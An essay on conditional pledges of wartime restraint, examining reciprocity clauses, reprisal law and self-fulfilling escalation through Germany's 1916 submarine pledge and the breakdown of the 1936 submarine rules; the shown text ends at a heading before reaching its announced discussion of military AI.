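# Conditional pledges of restraint in war: when they held, when they led to escalation, and what this means for military AI

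## What a conditional pledge is and how it could defeat itself

A conditional pledge is a public promise of restraint that lapses if an adversary takes a stated action. Germany gave one in September 1939, after Britain asked whether it would observe the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the treaty against poison gas and bacteriological warfare. Germany replied that it would observe the Protocol for the duration of the war, but reserved "full liberty of action" if the enemy infringed it. The reply is in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, because Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, read it to the House of Lords.

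Governments made promises of this kind in the twentieth century about submarines, the bombing of cities, poison gas and nuclear weapons. Such promises are attractive because a state gives up a weapon only for as long as its enemy does. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, examined past attempts to limit weapons, from the crossbow to cluster munitions, for lessons about military AI. They concluded that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armed forces in the heat of war, and that international disapproval does not. If that is right, a promise that includes the threat of reprisal should hold better than one that doesn't. But the same wording may also help cause the breach it is meant to prevent.

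### The parts of a clause

The German answer was two sentences long and left much open. Germany clearly promised not to use gas or bacteriological weapons. The trigger, meaning the act that releases a state from its promise, was any infringement of the Protocol by the enemy. The answer set no threshold, so on its plain words a single gas shell, fired by a local commander against orders, would have been enough. It also named no judge, so in practice Germany would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. "Full liberty of action" put no limit on the response. Germany could have answered gas with gas, which is retaliation in kind, or with something else, and on any scale. The answer also included no way to restore the pledge if the enemy stopped, apologised or punished the officer responsible.

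It was unclear from the first day whose conduct counted. Lord Strabolgi asked Halifax whether the German declarations on gas and on bombing covered all fronts, including Poland, or only the war between Germany and Britain. He added that he regarded an illegal attack on any ally as an attack on Britain. Halifax replied that he knew only what was in the text and could see no geographical limit there. In a war between coalitions, this part of the clause determines how many governments' conduct can release a state from its promise, so a bargain between two states may end because of what a third does.

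A conditional pledge is a promise of restraint that states when it will lapse. A plain threat, or "red line", states what a government will do if the other side crosses it, and need not limit the government's own conduct in the meantime. In practice the two overlap, and the German answer was also a warning. A conditional pledge also differs from an unconditional ban, which still binds the victim of a breach. Moir (2024), in *Reserving the objectionable*, gives the example of the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons, whose parties renounce them "under any circumstances", so a state that suffers a gas attack may not reply with gas.

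### Reprisal and reciprocity in the law of war

International lawyers had worked with conditions like these long before 1939. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) distinguishes two of them. Under the first, which concerns obligation, the law applies only between parties that have accepted the same commitments. Under the second, which concerns observance, a party may suspend its compliance when the enemy breaks the rules.

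The condition about obligation was written as a general participation clause, or *si omnes* clause. The Hague Convention of 1899 on land warfare bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it ceased to bind them once a state outside the treaty joined either side. One small state joining late could therefore release every party from the rules, regardless of how anyone had fought. The states that wrote the Geneva Conventions of 1949 abolished the clause, as the ILA Reporter, an international-law publication, notes, and undertook to respect the Conventions "in all circumstances". But Bryan Peeler argues in the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) that expectations of like treatment still shape what states do in war, and cites the regular prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine.

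Belligerent reprisal belongs with observance. It is an otherwise unlawful act in war, done to make an enemy stop its own unlawful acts, not for revenge. Moir sets out the British military manual's requirements. The enemy's violation must be serious and manifest. The state must try other reasonable means first, give notice, respond proportionately and announce publicly what it is doing and why. Only the highest level of government may authorise the reprisal, which must end when the enemy's violation ends. If the enemy expresses regret, promises not to repeat the offence and punishes the people immediately responsible, there is no longer a ground for reprisal. A reprisal need not be the same kind of act as the violation it answers.

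These rules fill nearly every gap that Berlin left in its answer on gas, but states at war may not be able to follow them. As Moir points out, there is usually no independent body to establish that the first violation happened. State A can allege a violation and retaliate, and State B can then deny it, treat A's retaliation as the first breach, and retaliate in turn. Germany and Britain both justified their escalating air raids in the Second World War as reprisals. Lawyers widely agree that carrying out reprisals tends to produce more violations, but they disagree about the effect of threatening them. Some credit the threat with much of the law's success. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can easily point to an atrocity that a threat prevented.

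Restoring restraint after a breach is also harder than preventing the breach. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, distinguishes a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something from a threat meant to make him stop. With the first, a side can set up the threat and wait, but with the second it generally has to start inflicting harm and continue until the adversary gives way. A reciprocity clause, the part of a pledge that makes one side's restraint depend on the other's, serves as a deterrent while the pledge holds. After a breach, the same clause has to compel the adversary to resume restraint.

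Treaties have restricted reprisals by protecting one group after another: prisoners of war in 1929, then the wounded, the shipwrecked and civilians under occupation in 1949, then enemy civilians in general under Additional Protocol I of 1977. According to Moir, the reprisals still open to states are mainly against enemy forces, either by using lawful weapons in an unlawful way or by using otherwise prohibited weapons that no treaty bans under all circumstances. So the old doctrine still has some force in the area where states make pledges about weapons.

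The United Kingdom did not accept all of this narrowing. When it ratified Protocol I on 28 January 1998, it attached a reservation, which the International Committee of the Red Cross prints in full in its notice *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998). Britain accepts the rules protecting civilians on the basis that its enemy will "scrupulously observe" them too. If the enemy makes "serious and deliberate" attacks on civilians, Britain may take measures that the Protocol forbids, for the sole purpose of compelling the enemy to stop. It may do so only after the enemy has disregarded a formal warning, and the decision must come from the highest level of government. The measures may not be disproportionate, breach the Geneva Conventions of 1949, or continue once the violations cease. According to Hansard (1998), the government told the Commons on the day of ratification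 that it was keeping the right "to threaten reprisals". The reservation is far more carefully drafted than the German text of 1939, but both let the state that claims to be the victim judge whether its enemy has broken the rules.

The reservation still appears to stand. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) treaty database lists it and records its extension to further territories in 2002. No other party to the Protocol has objected to it. In January 2022 Britain cited it to the UN's International Law Commission as evidence that customary law does not forbid reprisals against all civilians. Moir nonetheless thinks it invalid, because a right to attack civilians is incompatible with the object and purpose of a treaty written to protect them, and other states' silence cannot make it valid. No court has ruled on the point. Britain's stated view is that a state which makes an invalid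 reservation has not validly joined the treaty, so if Moir is right, Britain by its own reasoning has not validly joined the Protocol.

### How a clause could help to cause the breach

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" for "a false definition of the situation" that becomes true because people act on it (Merton 1948, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*). In his parable, depositors at a sound bank in 1932 hear that it is insolvent, rush to withdraw their money, and so ruin it. They then take the ruin as proof that the rumour was right. In another of his examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each counters the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to produce the war.

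*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives a stricter definition. X believes something about Y and acts on the belief, and the action makes the belief true. If X had believed something else, the outcome would have been different. At least some of the people involved must also mistakenly think that the belief merely reflected how things already stood. In one of the paper's cases, "reactive conflict", X thinks Y is aggressive and attacks, and Y attacks back. By analogy, a self-fulfilling clause helps to cause the breach it was written to guard against, by a party that would otherwise have held back.

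A conditional pledge could defeat itself because readiness to retaliate looks like readiness to strike first. A state needs gas, the means of delivering it and troops who can fight in it whether it plans to use gas first or only in reply. A rival that sees the depots may decide that the promise is a cover, and arm or act accordingly. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the pledge's retaliation clause, since a state that had promised nothing would probably have armed as well.

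An accident or a false report can also be mistaken for a breach. A crew bombs the wrong target, a store of shells leaks, or a frightened unit reports gas where there was none. If the threshold for a breach is low and the supposed victim decides whether it has been met, that government believes it is free to retaliate, and its response is the first real violation. The enemy, believing it has kept its own pledge, sees an unprovoked breach and can invoke its own clause. Schelling thought it unreasonable to deny, even in principle, that a government might take an irrevocable step on a false alarm. False reports would occur without the clause too, but the clause gives the government a ready-made conclusion to draw from them, that its pledge no longer binds it.

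Each side may also expect the other to strike first. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asks whether such fears reinforce each other. In its example, a householder meets a burglar and both have guns. Even if neither wants to shoot, each may reason about the other's reasoning until he concludes "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must". Schelling found that, for the most part, this spiral cannot trap two people who calculate correctly.

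In his model, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side and simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. Each side also has some probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or error, and both sides know these figures. Restraint survives if *P* is below 1 − *h* for each of them. Suppose *h* is 0.5, so the limit is also 0.5. If each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking wrongly, choosing restraint is worth 0.64 and choosing to attack is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If one side's figure rises to 0.8, both attack at once. The move from restraint to attack is not gradual, and while both figures stay below the limit, fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the original risk.

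The spiral returns when Schelling relaxes the assumptions. Nervous people become more likely to shoot as they grow more frightened, and each can see that the other is nervous. Governments with imperfect warning systems can do much the same thing without panicking. When they fear attack, they require less evidence before they respond, which makes them more likely to respond to a false alarm. This gives the other side good reason to require less evidence too. Both would be better off agreeing to respond more slowly, but neither can observe how much evidence the other will require in an emergency.

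Schelling's model was meant for all-out war and applies only loosely to a promise about one weapon. Still, it suggests that restraint depends on how much a side gains by using the weapon first. If it gains little, *h* is small, and even deep distrust of the enemy is no reason to break the restraint, but if it gains nearly everything, a slight doubt is enough. The model also suggests that a clear clause might calm matters, because restraint in the model depends on both sides knowing the risks, and a clear clause tells the enemy exactly what would bring retaliation.

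Finally, a government can use a clause as a pretext, claiming a breach to justify a step it has already decided on for other reasons. This is probably the most common suspicion about reprisals. The United Nations War Crimes Commission, whose history Moir quotes, called them "a convenient cloak for disregarding the laws of war". But a pretext is not self-fulfilment in the strict sense, because belief in the breach does not cause the step. Biggs raises the same objection to Merton's account of segregated schooling in America. If white officials underfunded black schools out of hatred, and professed a belief in black inferiority to excuse it, changing the belief alone would not have changed the budget. Similarly, a government that has decided on unrestricted attack will carry it out whether or not its enemy provides an excuse.

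Biggs allows that a cynical leader can set off a genuine self-fulfilling process if he needs to deceive other people. Suppose a cabinet wants to break a restraint, but its parliament, allies or officers would stop it unless they believed that the enemy had broken the restraint first. The pledge's conditional clause then affects the outcome even though the people invoking it are lying.

### The causal test

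The test is therefore whether the party that broke the restraint would have kept it without the clause. The best evidence is what decision-makers wrote in private before the alleged breach. If they had already decided to abandon the restraint, the clause was at most an excuse. If they were holding back and changed course because they believed a report of enemy conduct, the case for self-fulfilment is much stronger, and stronger still if the report was false. If the enemy really did break the rule first, for its own reasons, the clause worked as intended, whether or not the results were good.

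"Had the clause not existed" could mean that the state made the same promise without the condition, or that it made no promise at all. Many governments would never have made the unconditional promise, so the realistic alternative is often a state that promised nothing and held back, if it did, only from self-interest. Removing the clause also removes whatever deterrence it provided. In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite of the self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that what it predicts does not happen. A reciprocity clause that works is something like that, because warning of a breach helps prevent one.

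People can also easily see self-fulfilment where there was none, because the story is so neat. Biggs reviews the statistical work on American bank failures, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, which he identifies as the setting of Merton's parable. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. The banks that failed in the 1930s mostly differed from the survivors before the runs began.

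## Germany's submarine pledge to the United States, 1916–1917

The causal test requires private papers, and these survive for the submarine pledge Germany gave the United States in May 1916. A German parliamentary committee collected them in 1919 and 1920 while investigating why wartime peace moves had failed. Gay's *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* reprints the committee's report along with memoirs by several of the men involved. One of them, Karl Helfferich, treasury secretary and later vice-chancellor, opposed breaking the pledge. He wrote with hindsight and had a reputation to defend, so his account of his own foresight warrants some caution.

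### Prize rules and the submarine

Prize rules required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it and get everyone aboard to safety before sinking it. A cruiser, with armour and heavy guns, could do this at little risk. A submarine's only real protection was staying out of sight. If it surfaced to stop a steamer, the steamer could ram it or sink it with a few shots. The British increased the danger with Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as merchant ships, whose crews let a submarine come close before raising the British flag and opening fire. The German navy also obtained British instructions telling the captains of armed merchant ships to attack submarines where possible.

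Submarines could still sink ships under the rules. In April 1916 Admiral Eduard von Capelle, the navy secretary, told his colleagues that surfaced submarines using their guns already accounted for the great majority of sinkings. But following the rules meant giving up surprise, and with it much of the fear that might keep neutral ships in port. Governments restated these rules for submarines in 1936.

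### Claims of reprisal, 1914–1916

Both sides departed from the older law of naval war, and each blamed the other. Britain declared the North Sea a war zone in November 1914, citing German minelaying, and its blockade cut off food as well as arms. On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone in which it would attack enemy shipping by every means. It called this a response to Britain and said its submarines had orders to spare neutral ships they could recognise. In March Britain retaliated for the submarine zone by ordering its navy to stop all goods going to or from Germany.

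For a few weeks in early 1915, a direct bargain between Britain and Germany looked possible. On 22 February the United States proposed that submarines be used against merchant ships only to stop and search them, that merchant ships stop flying neutral flags as a disguise, and that Britain let food through to German civilians under American supervision. Germany agreed on 28 February, though it also asked for raw materials. Britain refused on 13 March, saying that Germany had not fully accepted a further proposal about sea mines. The plan would have tied each enemy's restraint to the other's. After it failed, Germany was bargaining over its submarines with the United States, a neutral country that did not control the British blockade.

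In May 1915 a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing 128 Americans. The Lusitania Resource's *Wilson Notes* records that President Woodrow Wilson rejected the argument that the British blockade excused such attacks. In a July note, his government told Germany that a state should stop retaliating if it could not do so without harming neutrals. The government also offered in that note to work with Germany for the freedom of the seas, whoever was violating it.

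On 5 August Helfferich proposed that submarines follow American principles "until further notice" if the United States acted against the blockade. Germany would reserve the right to stop following them if this brought no result within a reasonable time. The Foreign Office did not support him, and the naval staff opposed him. Two weeks later a submarine torpedoed another liner, the *Arabic*, and Germany came close to war with the United States. Germany then promised that its submarines would warn passenger ships before attacking and give the civilians on board half an hour to get off, according to *Sussex Pledge* (De Santiago Ramos, 2015). Helfferich thought it impossible to attach terms about Britain at such a moment, so the *Arabic* pledge had no condition.

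Germany's September 1915 pledge not to sink liners without warning lasted about half a year. In February 1916 Germany decided to let its submarines sink armed enemy merchant ships without warning, although a commander could hardly make out a ship's guns through a periscope. On 24 March the commander of the submarine UB-29 mistook the *Sussex*, an unarmed Channel ferry, for a minelayer and torpedoed it. The ferry stayed afloat, but at least fifty people died. On 18 April Wilson's government threatened to break off diplomatic relations unless Germany immediately abandoned its current methods of submarine warfare against passenger and freight ships.

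### The German note of 4 May 1916

German ministers met over Easter and agreed that they would almost certainly have to give way. Helfferich revived his idea of linking the concession to American action against Britain, and the ministers considered whether to call this a "condition" or only an "expectation". The Spanish ambassador told them in confidence that Washington would treat a conditional concession as insufficient and break off relations, which would lead to war. They chose an expectation and deliberately left the clause vague, because Germany wanted the freedom that a condition would give it without using the word.

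The army nearly stopped the concession. General Erich von Falkenhayn, chief of the General Staff, told the Kaiser that the army would have to give up the attack on Verdun if the submarine campaign stopped. The Kaiser told his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, to choose between America and Verdun. By 1 May the Kaiser had come to favor avoiding a break with the United States.

In *Germany's Response to U.S. Ultimatum Regarding Unrestricted U-Boat Warfare*, the foreign minister, von Jagow (1916), made the promise near the end of a long complaint about Britain. He reported it as an order the fleet had already received. The order formally accepted the prize rules in full, barring submarines from sinking merchant ships "without warning and without saving human lives", inside or outside the war zone, unless the ships tried to escape or resisted.

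Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, told Wilson that the note had all the elements of a "gold brick" swindle. In *The Secretary of State to President Wilson*, he compared the new order with the old ones as Germany described them. As far as he could see, only enemy freighters in the war zone gained any protection, whereas American complaints had mostly concerned passenger ships. The new order's value would depend on whether submarine commanders now applied the rules in the ordinary way.

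Jagow then qualified the order, writing that neutrals could not expect Germany, fighting for its existence, to limit an effective weapon for their sake if the enemy could go on breaking the law at will. He wrote that Germany did not doubt that the United States would "demand and insist" that Britain immediately observe the pre-war rules, which the Americans had set out in protests of December 1914 and November 1915. In the last sentence, he wrote that if American efforts did not bring all the belligerents to follow "the laws of humanity", Germany would face a new situation and must keep "complete liberty of decision".

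This was an odd reciprocity clause, because Germany made the promise to the United States but made it depend on the conduct of Britain, which the Americans could protest about but not control. Britain was already doing what Germany objected to, so Germany had grounds for release from the day it made the pledge. Jagow set no date by which American efforts had to succeed, did not define how much British compliance would be enough, and promised no warning before Germany ended its restraint. In practice, Germany could keep the pledge for as long as it suited and then declare that the American efforts had failed.

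Britain had little reason to help keep the German pledge in force, because the United States might enter the war on the British side if Germany resumed its attacks. Britain rejected the American protest about the blockade on 24 April, and in July Britain and France announced that they no longer considered themselves bound by the Declaration of London, the 1909 code of naval law. Helfferich suspected that the Allies saw an advantage in renewed German attacks, but he offered no proof, and they had ample reason to keep the blockade anyway.

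### The American reply and two versions of one pledge

Lansing replied on 8 May in a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Germany (Gerard)* (Office of the Historian, 1916). He accepted what he called Germany's abandonment of its old policy. He said he took it for granted that Germany did not mean to make its restraint depend on American negotiations with anyone else, though he conceded that parts of its note could be read that way. To prevent any misunderstanding, he refused even to discuss the idea, writing that "Responsibility in such matters is single, not joint; absolute, not relative."

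Lansing must have seen the condition. *German-American Relations*, a collection of cables that reached New Zealand by 6 May, reported that the note left Germany free if the United States did not make Britain comply. But in another letter, headed *The Secretary of State to President Wilson*, Lansing drafted a press statement announcing that Germany had yielded, and Wilson approved it. In the Office of the Historian's *German reply of May 4, 1916*, the department's editors likewise describe the American note in its heading as "accepting the German assurances as unconditional".

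Germany never answered the American rejection of its reservation. To answer, it would have had to either drop the reservation or insist on it and risk the break it had just avoided. Its silence left the two governments with different understandings of the pledge. Germany took it as a suspension of unrestricted submarine warfare, which it could resume once the Americans had failed to change British conduct. The United States thought Germany had given up the practice, and that any return to it would bring the break Wilson had threatened in April. The reservation therefore could not protect Germany from the reaction it most feared, because the United States had announced in advance that British conduct would make no difference. James Gerard, the American ambassador in Berlin, predicted that public opinion would force a return to ruthless submarine warfare, perhaps in the autumn and at any rate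 by about February or March 1917.

### The decision to resume

The pledge held for almost nine months, with some incidents. At first the navy did more than Germany had promised. It stopped attacking merchant ships in British waters altogether, rather than attacking them under prize rules, and monthly sinkings fell from 225,000 tons in April to 101,000 in June. In October it returned to those waters under prize rules, and sinkings rose to 394,000 tons that month and 416,000 in December.

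Meanwhile, Germany's expectation had plainly failed. After Britain and France renounced the Declaration of London in July, the German government had as good a case as it would ever have for release from its pledge, but did not use it. When the naval staff asked for unrestricted submarine warfare at the end of August, the army's new commanders, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg and General Erich Ludendorff, held back because Romania had just joined the Allies and Germany had no troops to spare if other neutrals followed. Bucharest fell on 6 December, and two days later Hindenburg asked for unrestricted warfare to begin by the end of January.

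On 22 December 1916 the chief of the naval staff sent Hindenburg the case for unrestricted submarine warfare. Von Holtzendorff (1916), in *Chief of the Admiralty Staff Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff*, estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, some 3 million of it neutral. He expected unrestricted submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and to frighten away two-fifths of the neutral ships, another 1.2 million tons. Britain would then lose 4.2 million tons, or 39 per cent of the total. Under prize rules, submarines would sink about 400,000 tons a month, or roughly 18 per cent of the total in five months, even if they could attack armed ships on sight. Holtzendorff was sure that Britain would sue for peace if it lost 39 per cent, and thought that a loss of 18 per cent could not bring this about.

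Holtzendorff argued that the campaign had to start by 1 February so that Britain would give in before the summer harvest. He also wanted it to begin as soon as Germany announced it, because any delay would give Britain and the neutrals time to prepare and would reduce their fear. He accepted that it would mean a break with the United States. He did not mention the reservation of 4 May, or argue that American failure to meet it had released Germany from its word. In Schelling's terms, he was promising Hindenburg that breaking restraint would win the war, and hardly any restraint could have survived once a government believed that.

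The military leaders agreed on 8 January 1917 to insist on the campaign, and to have Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg replaced if he refused. When he arrived at headquarters in Pless the next day, the head of the Kaiser's naval office told him the Kaiser had already made up his mind. Hindenburg and Ludendorff wanted relief for the Western Front before an expected spring offensive, and they took responsibility for the military consequences, including American entry. The chancellor gave way. According to the parliamentary committee, everyone there understood that the decision meant war with the United States. Later that month Wilson privately renewed an offer to mediate, but submarines had already left port with their new orders, and the navy told Bethmann Hollweg it could not recall them. The committee doubted this, but did not think a recall would have changed the outcome.

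The German ambassador, Bernstorff, announced the campaign in Washington on 31 January. *The German Ambassador (Bernstorff) to the Secretary of State* enclosed a memorandum invoking the freedom of action that Germany had reserved on 4 May, but on different grounds. In May, Germany had reserved that freedom in case American efforts failed to make Britain obey the law. Now it claimed that the Allies' "openly disclosed intentions" to take German provinces, destroy Austria-Hungary and annihilate Turkey had restored its freedom. Bernstorff's covering letter did complain that Britain had persisted with the blockade despite American efforts, which was close to the original condition. The German government could have relied on that complaint, but it based its release from the pledge on the Allies' war aims, which its May reservation did not cover.

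The dates do not fit either, because the Allies disclosed those aims in a reply to Wilson that the French prime minister handed over on 10 January, the day after the decision at Pless. On 8 January, Bethmann Hollweg, Helfferich and Arthur Zimmermann, the new foreign secretary, had agreed that Germany should wait for that reply before deciding.

The campaign also did not meet the usual tests for a belligerent reprisal. Germany gave only a day's notice, with a short grace period for neutral ships already on their way. It did not offer to stop if Britain relaxed the blockade, and its declared purpose was to end the war quickly.

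On 3 February Lansing broke off relations in *The Secretary of State to the German Ambassador (Bernstorff)* (Office of the Historian). He quoted the exchange of the previous spring and noted that Germany had never answered the American note of 8 May. Wilson (1917), in *President Wilson's Speech to Congress Regarding Unrestricted U-Boat Warfare*, accused Germany of withdrawing a "solemn assurance" without warning. Both men quoted Jagow's remark about what neutrals could expect but left out his sentence reserving liberty of decision. In a private memorandum, *Secretary of State Robert Lansing’s Memorandum on the Severing of Diplomatic Relations*, Lansing recalled telling Wilson that the ultimatum of April 1916 left them no milder option. The United States entered the war on 6 April.

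### Forecast and result

Holtzendorff was right about the sinkings. Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* gives an average of 629,862 tons a month for the first four months and 506,069 for the next two. But he was wrong that these losses would make Britain ask for peace by August 1917. The British ploughed up grassland and mixed other flours into their bread, which saved about thirteen weeks' supply of wheat flour. They also gave grain priority at sea, and four ships could carry the grain Britain needed for a day. Holtzendorff had dismissed convoys as easy targets, yet only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy were lost, whether to submarines or other causes. He had also expected too few American troops to arrive to matter, but half a million were at the front by the summer of 1918.

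### Did the condition matter?

There is strong evidence that the clause was a pretext in January 1917. Germany had grounds to invoke it for months and did so only when the army was ready. Holtzendorff based his case on shipping tonnage and harvests, and Herwig found that even Holtzendorff's opponents argued on those terms. The parliamentary committee named belief in a certain and quick victory as the fundamental cause of the decision and did not list the clause among the causes. Germany would probably have abandoned its pledge on the same day even if the pledge had been unconditional.

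The condition may nonetheless have helped the advocates of unrestricted warfare. Because Germany had promised restraint only for the time being, they never had to argue for breaking a permanent commitment. They also gained a grievance when the United States did not act against the British blockade as Germany had expected. When a Reichstag committee debated submarines in October 1916, Helfferich noticed growing bitterness that Germany had yielded while the Americans did nothing about the blockade. On 7 October the Centre Party, whose votes were decisive, declared that the chancellor should essentially follow the army command, and that the Reichstag would support ruthless submarine warfare if the army chose it. This declaration badly weakened the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg. But members were also angry about American munitions sales, and they had heard that the navy now had more and better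 submarines and that Britain faced a poor harvest. Germans had been complaining of one-sided American neutrality since early 1915, well before the clause existed. The clause probably increased the pressure on the chancellor, but it is unlikely to have created that pressure.

The justification in the January note may have mattered more after the decision than before it. Helfferich considered resigning when he heard about the decision at Pless. He stayed, and wrote that the Allies' reply to Wilson made staying somewhat easier, because its war aims seemed to him to prove Germany's right to extreme self-defence. A government needs to keep doubters like him, but Germany would have sent out the submarines even if he had resigned.

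If the clause had a larger effect, it was probably in May 1916. Early that year German ministers had refused to call the sinking of the *Lusitania* illegal, partly because they thought doing so would mean permanently giving up the harsher form of submarine warfare. A promise with a way out was easier for such a government to make, and the clause may explain some of the nine months of restraint that followed. Helfferich valued it for that reason. His account doesn't show that it persuaded the Kaiser, who said he agreed because Germany had to avoid a break with America.

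## The 1936 submarine rules and their collapse, 1939–1941

After the First World War, the naval powers wrote the prize rules into a treaty, without the kind of condition Germany had attached to its 1916 promise. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 bound submarines to the same law as surface warships. The rest of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit, and a protocol signed in London that November repeated it word for word so that more states could join. The Swedish legal database lagen.nu lists 53 parties in *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936). Germany joined, and the UK government's *Submarine Warfare 1936 Status list* includes landlocked Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia.

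A 1937 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past prints the rule in full. A warship may not sink or disable a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. The ship's boats count as a place of safety only if land is close enough, or another vessel is there to take people aboard, given the sea and weather at the time. The two exceptions are "persistent refusal to stop on being duly summoned" and "active resistance to visit or search".

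Both exceptions depend on what a particular ship does when a warship meets it. The rule did not release a state whose enemy had broken it, and it did not cover armed merchant ships separately. A government that wanted its own restraint to depend on the enemy's had to rely on the general doctrine of reprisal or stretch the exceptions, and in the autumn of 1939 Germany mainly stretched the exceptions.

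### The *Athenia* and the British measures

When Germany attacked Poland, eighteen of its twenty-six ocean-going submarines were already in position around the British Isles, with strict orders to obey the rules. Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, repeated the orders on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, attributes the orders to Hitler, who hoped to avoid conflict with Britain and America and remembered how unrestricted attacks had hurt Germany in the previous war. Germany also gave up little by showing restraint at that stage, because only about a third of the ocean-going boats could normally be on station at once, and Dönitz thought he needed 300 to do the job.

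That evening the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* about 250 miles northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. The submarine's commander, Lemp, said he had mistaken the liner for an armed auxiliary cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro found that the ship was not zigzagging and had its lights on. The evening was clear, and U-30 had come close enough to see that the ship had no guns. Legro blames training that taught submarine crews to be aggressive but hardly taught them to identify targets. Otto Kranzbühler, who defended Dönitz after the war, called the attack an honest mistake. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, he cites Lemp's log, which showed that Lemp kept to the prize rules for the rest of the patrol. Both explanations could be right. Berlin had certainly not ordered the attack, and Hitler and the head of the navy, Erich Raeder,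 at first refused to believe that a German submarine was responsible.

They learned the truth when Lemp came home at the end of September. The naval command decided against a court martial and ordered strict secrecy. Dönitz put Lemp under arrest for carelessness and had the submarine's log entry on the sinking replaced with a false one. Punishing Lemp might have helped remove Britain's grounds for a reprisal, but Germany could not tell Britain about the punishment without admitting the attack.

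Britain treated the sinking as deliberate and took defensive measures, many of which it had already planned in a handbook of instructions for the merchant navy that the Admiralty issued in 1938. Soon after the war began, the Admiralty armed merchant ships, put many of them in escorted convoys and told them to radio their position whenever they sighted a submarine. On 1 October it announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if they could. Legro thinks that some of the British measures broke the spirit of the Protocol, if not its letter. The sinking of the *Athenia* probably made the measures easier to justify and may have sped them up, but the handbook suggests that Britain would have armed its ships anyway.

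Each measure made sense for a merchant captain who might be torpedoed without warning, but it also made the prize rules more dangerous for a submarine to follow. Guns and ramming threatened a surfaced submarine, as they had in the previous war. The radio reports could bring warships or aircraft while it waited for the crew to abandon ship, and in a convoy the escort was already there.

A merchant captain, too, had good reason to stop, stay off the radio and not fight only if he believed the submarine would let his crew live. Every sinking without warning weakened that belief and gave him more reason to run, report the submarine or fight.

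### The German orders

According to the Nuremberg judgment on Dönitz, reproduced on the history website PHDN, on 21 September 1939 Germany ordered attacks on all ships, including neutral ones, that sailed the English Channel at night without lights. The next day a naval staff officer suggested going further and giving "silent approval" for submarines to sink darkened ships wherever only British vessels sailed. Commanders would write in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never passed on such an order. Legro points out that Lemp had given the same excuse for sinking the *Athenia*.

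Dönitz also ordered attacks on merchant ships in convoy and on any ship that refused to stop or used its radio after sighting a submarine. The Protocol already allowed an attack on a ship that persistently refused to stop. It did not mention radio, but Germany argued that a ship reporting a submarine's position was working for the British navy.

The largest step against British shipping came on 17 October, when Dönitz ordered submarines to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. He reasoned that every British ship could be expected to resist, given the Admiralty's instructions to captains. But the Protocol's exception for "active resistance" covered what a ship did after a warship tried to search it. Under Dönitz's order, a ship could lose its protection before it had seen the submarine, even if it was unarmed and its captain meant to obey.

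The reports of armed and hostile merchant ships were real, but the German navy also wanted more freedom. Legro found that German submariners cited the British measures when they pressed their superiors to lift the restrictions. According to Kranzbühler, by 3 September the naval command had drafted an order to attack armed merchant ships without warning, alongside its orders to obey the rules. He took this as a sign that Germany was unprepared for war with Britain and was only then thinking about how to fight it. In a memorandum of 15 October, the staff accepted that naval warfare should in principle stay within the law, but said that Germany should take any measure that might decide the war, even if this created new law. They recommended waiting to see what Britain did before going beyond the order of 17 October.

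Germany soon extended the attacks to neutral shipping, for which the British orders were a much weaker excuse. On 24 November it warned neutrals that it could no longer take their safety for granted around the British Isles and the French coast, because submarines and armed Allied merchant ships often fought there. On 1 January 1940, on Hitler's instructions, the submarine command ordered attacks on all Greek merchant ships in the waters around Britain, and on ships of every nationality in part of the Bristol Channel. Five days later it added an area of the North Sea. On 18 January it let submarines sink ships without warning near the enemy coast, wherever "the use of mines can be pretended", but exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships.

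Kranzbühler admitted in court that the pretence about mines was mainly political, meant to let Germany tell neutral governments that its submarines had not sunk their ships. He defended the exemptions by saying that Germany spared countries that were willing and able to keep war supplies off their ships. Even on his account, Germany treated neutrals according to their usefulness to Britain, and none of this was a response to a neutral's breach of the Protocol.

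The United States had also made these orders less risky for Germany. In 1916 an American threat had held German submarines back, but by 1940 American law kept American ships out of the waters around Britain. The January order on Greek ships used the boundary of the zone set by that law. In *The Victory of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (2009), Joel Holwitt, a historian and submarine officer, argues that this neutrality legislation helped clear the way for the German campaign because it ensured that the United States would not defend its rights as a neutral.

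### Did either government want this?

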